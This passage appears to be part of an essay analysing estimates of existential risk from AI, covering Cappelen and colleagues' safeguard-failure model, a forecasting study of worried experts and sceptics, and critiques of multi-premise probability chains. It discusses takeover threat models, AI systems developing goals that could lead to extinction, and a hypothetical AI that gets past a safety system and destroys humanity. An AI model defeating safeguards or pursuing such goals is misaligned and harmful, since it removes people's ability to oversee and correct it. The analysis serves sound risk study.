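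Multiplying the failure probabilities of the four safeguards magnifies disagreements about each one. The strong optimist gives each safeguard a 90% chance of working and the pessimist gives it 10%, so the pessimist's risk of destruction is 6,561 times the optimist's. For someone who gives each safeguard between a 5% and a 25% chance, Cappelen and colleagues report a risk of roughly 24% to 81%, but the lower figure should be 0.75⁴, or about 32%.

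They conclude that the risk is at least 5%. If extremely powerful AI has even a 20% chance of arriving, keeping the total below 5% requires a more than 75% chance that alignment or oversight will work. That is a useful challenge to anyone who is confident of survival but has not said why. However, their definition of destruction includes not only extinction but also a drastic fall in population and the loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices, and their estimate covers the next few thousand years.

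Starting from survival also affects the burden of proof. *AI survival stories, types of risk, and the precautionary principle*, a reply in the same journal, observes that the method assumes powerful AI will destroy humanity and then looks for what might prevent it. The method is good for exposing optimists' assumptions about institutions, but listing the ways to survive doesn't make any of them less likely.

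### Why forecasters disagree

If the dispute were mainly about society, people who disagree about the risk should also disagree about how well governments and companies will respond. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues investigated this in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, a study for the Forecasting Research Institute. In spring 2023 they brought together 11 specialists who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of whom were "superforecasters", people with a record of unusually accurate predictions.

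The two groups read and argued for eight weeks. The median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 fell from 25% to 20% among the worried participants and rose from 0.10% to 0.12% among the sceptics. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding does not seem to explain the gap.

Nor did they disagree about whether AI would become very capable. Both medians gave about a 90% chance that, by 2100, AI would surpass people's mental performance in more than 95% of economically relevant fields. Rosenberg and colleagues found four main disagreements:

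- how soon AI would be far beyond people in every relevant field
- how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to human extinction
- whether killing everyone would remain difficult
- how well society would respond

The first three correspond roughly to b, m and t, and the fourth could affect all of them.

On the fourth point, sceptics argued that governments are usually good at regulation and had already slowed self-driving cars. They also expected warnings about AI to prompt action that would make the predicted harm less likely. Worried participants replied that regulation usually follows an accident, and that governments had handled nuclear weapons and climate change poorly.

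Rosenberg and colleagues also asked how various events, mostly before 2030, would affect participants' estimates. The table shows how many would become less worried.

| Event | Worried group | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| AI regulation | 11 of 11 | 6 of 11 |
| A six-month pause | 7 of 8 | 2 of 9 |
| A solution to alignment | 8 of 8 | 7 of 10 |
| A war between major powers | 7 of 7 | 6 of 10 |

The people most afraid of AI were therefore the most likely to think regulation would help. If fear of extinction came from ignoring institutions, one would expect the opposite. Several sceptics thought regulation would make no difference, perhaps because they already considered the risk tiny. War presumably reduces the worry because it would slow AI down.

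Views on society's response seem to explain part of the gap, but the study does not measure how much. The table counts people and does not show how far their estimates would move. Even if good regulation halved the worried group's estimate to 10%, that estimate would still be about 80 times the sceptics'.

Sceptics also gave low figures because they thought people are hard to wipe out. One mentioned Iqaluit, a Canadian town of nearly 10,000 people reachable only by air or sea. Another pointed out that about three-quarters of people in Papua New Guinea live in rural areas at subsistence level, so more than seven million might survive there alone. The worried group answered that a superintelligence could invent new weapons or change the world until nobody lived out of reach. This disagreement is about t, and much of it concerns how capable the system would be.

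The gap narrowed when Rosenberg and colleagues asked about the next thousand years and included severe harms short of extinction, such as the death of half the population. The worried group then gave a median of 40% and the sceptics 30%. So the estimates of 20% and 0.12% show that the groups disagreed mainly about how soon the harm might come and whether it would include extinction, and much less about whether AI could do terrible harm.

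Forecasting records do not show which group to believe. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* checked 38 predictions from an earlier, larger exercise and found that superforecasters and specialists did about equally well overall. Both groups underestimated AI's progress on three ability tests, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. That is a reason to doubt slow timelines, but it is little help in estimating m or t. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reported that experts and superforecasters surveyed in May and June 2026 both thought AI more likely than not to cause a major harmful event by 2050, though such an event could fall far short of extinction.

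### Ignorance, dependence and long chains

Two people can give the same probability for different reasons. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026) illustrates this with a six-sided die. You have seen three sides, one with a star and two blank, so you might estimate the chance of rolling a star at 1/3. But you have firm evidence for a star on only one of the six sides, and as many as four could have one.

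Lohn argues that most uncertainty about AI catastrophe comes from missing information. A forecaster who says 25% might have strong evidence that catastrophe is unlikely, or almost no evidence either way. He recommends assessing the strength of the evidence for a catastrophe separately from the strength of the evidence against it. The three-factor calculation can at least use ranges. If m could be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.97 and t anywhere from 0.4 to 0.98, then m × t could be anywhere from 0.12 to 0.95, and the calculation cannot show whether the outcome claim is true.

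The factors also depend on each other. Suppose the racing and restrained worlds in the first example are equally likely. The average values of b, m and t are 0.65, 0.45 and 0.55, which multiply to 0.161. But the average risk is halfway between 0.378 and 0.048, or 0.213. Multiplying the averages understates the danger because the high values occur together. Learning that somebody had built superintelligence would raise the probability of being in the racing world from 50% to 69%, which would also raise the expected values of m and t.

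Lowering one factor can even raise another. Cappelen and colleagues imagine that in 2030 a safety system stops an AI from destroying a small city. Because nothing terrible happens, nobody bans further development, and in 2040 a stronger AI gets past the safety system and destroys humanity. They conclude that people who hope for a ban should prepare to make political use of accidents, and that some safety work has a hidden downside. The scenario is possible, but it is a weak reason to let an accident happen, because people would certainly die and a ban might not follow. Cappelen and colleagues accept that preventing a particular accident may still be right.

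Long chains of probabilities cause trouble of their own. Ten premises at 80% each give a total of only 11%, so an author can make almost any conclusion look unlikely by dividing the argument finely enough. Yudkowsky calls this the "Multiple Stage Fallacy". Carlsmith took the problem seriously and lists three ways his method could mislead:

- People may fail to imagine properly that the earlier premises have turned out true.
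- They may be reluctant to give any premise a very high probability.
- The conclusion could be true even if a premise is false, so the product is a lower bound.

He reworked his argument with three premises instead of six and again got about 5%, but admitted he was used to thinking in terms of the original six.

Dividing time into years can push the answer the other way. Cappelen and colleagues argue that oversight would have to work almost perfectly for thousands of years, because small risks accumulate. A constant risk of 0.1% a year, for example, adds up to about 63% over a thousand years. But the yearly risk might fall if people learn to control AI better, or rise if they keep building more dangerous systems.

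Some sceptics distrust the whole method. In one discussion that Rosenberg and colleagues recorded, a sceptic with the pseudonym Blake said that existing safeguards did not look sufficient and that he did not know whether people would invent better ones in time. His forecast was still about one in a thousand. The worried participant, called Wesley, could not see how those answers were consistent. The moderator suggested that Blake was leaving room for countless possibilities he had not thought of, and Wesley asked why nearly all of those should turn out well. Neither persuaded the other. Blake was right that a list of factors can omit something important, but an unknown possibility can make things worse as easily as better.

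Comparisons of risk between worlds are less sensitive to errors than the totals are. If a forecaster overestimated t by the same proportion in both worlds, correcting the mistake would reduce both risks but leave the racing world nearly eight times as dangerous as the restrained one. The outcome claim is more sensitive, because a modest error in m or t is enough to bring their product below 0.95.
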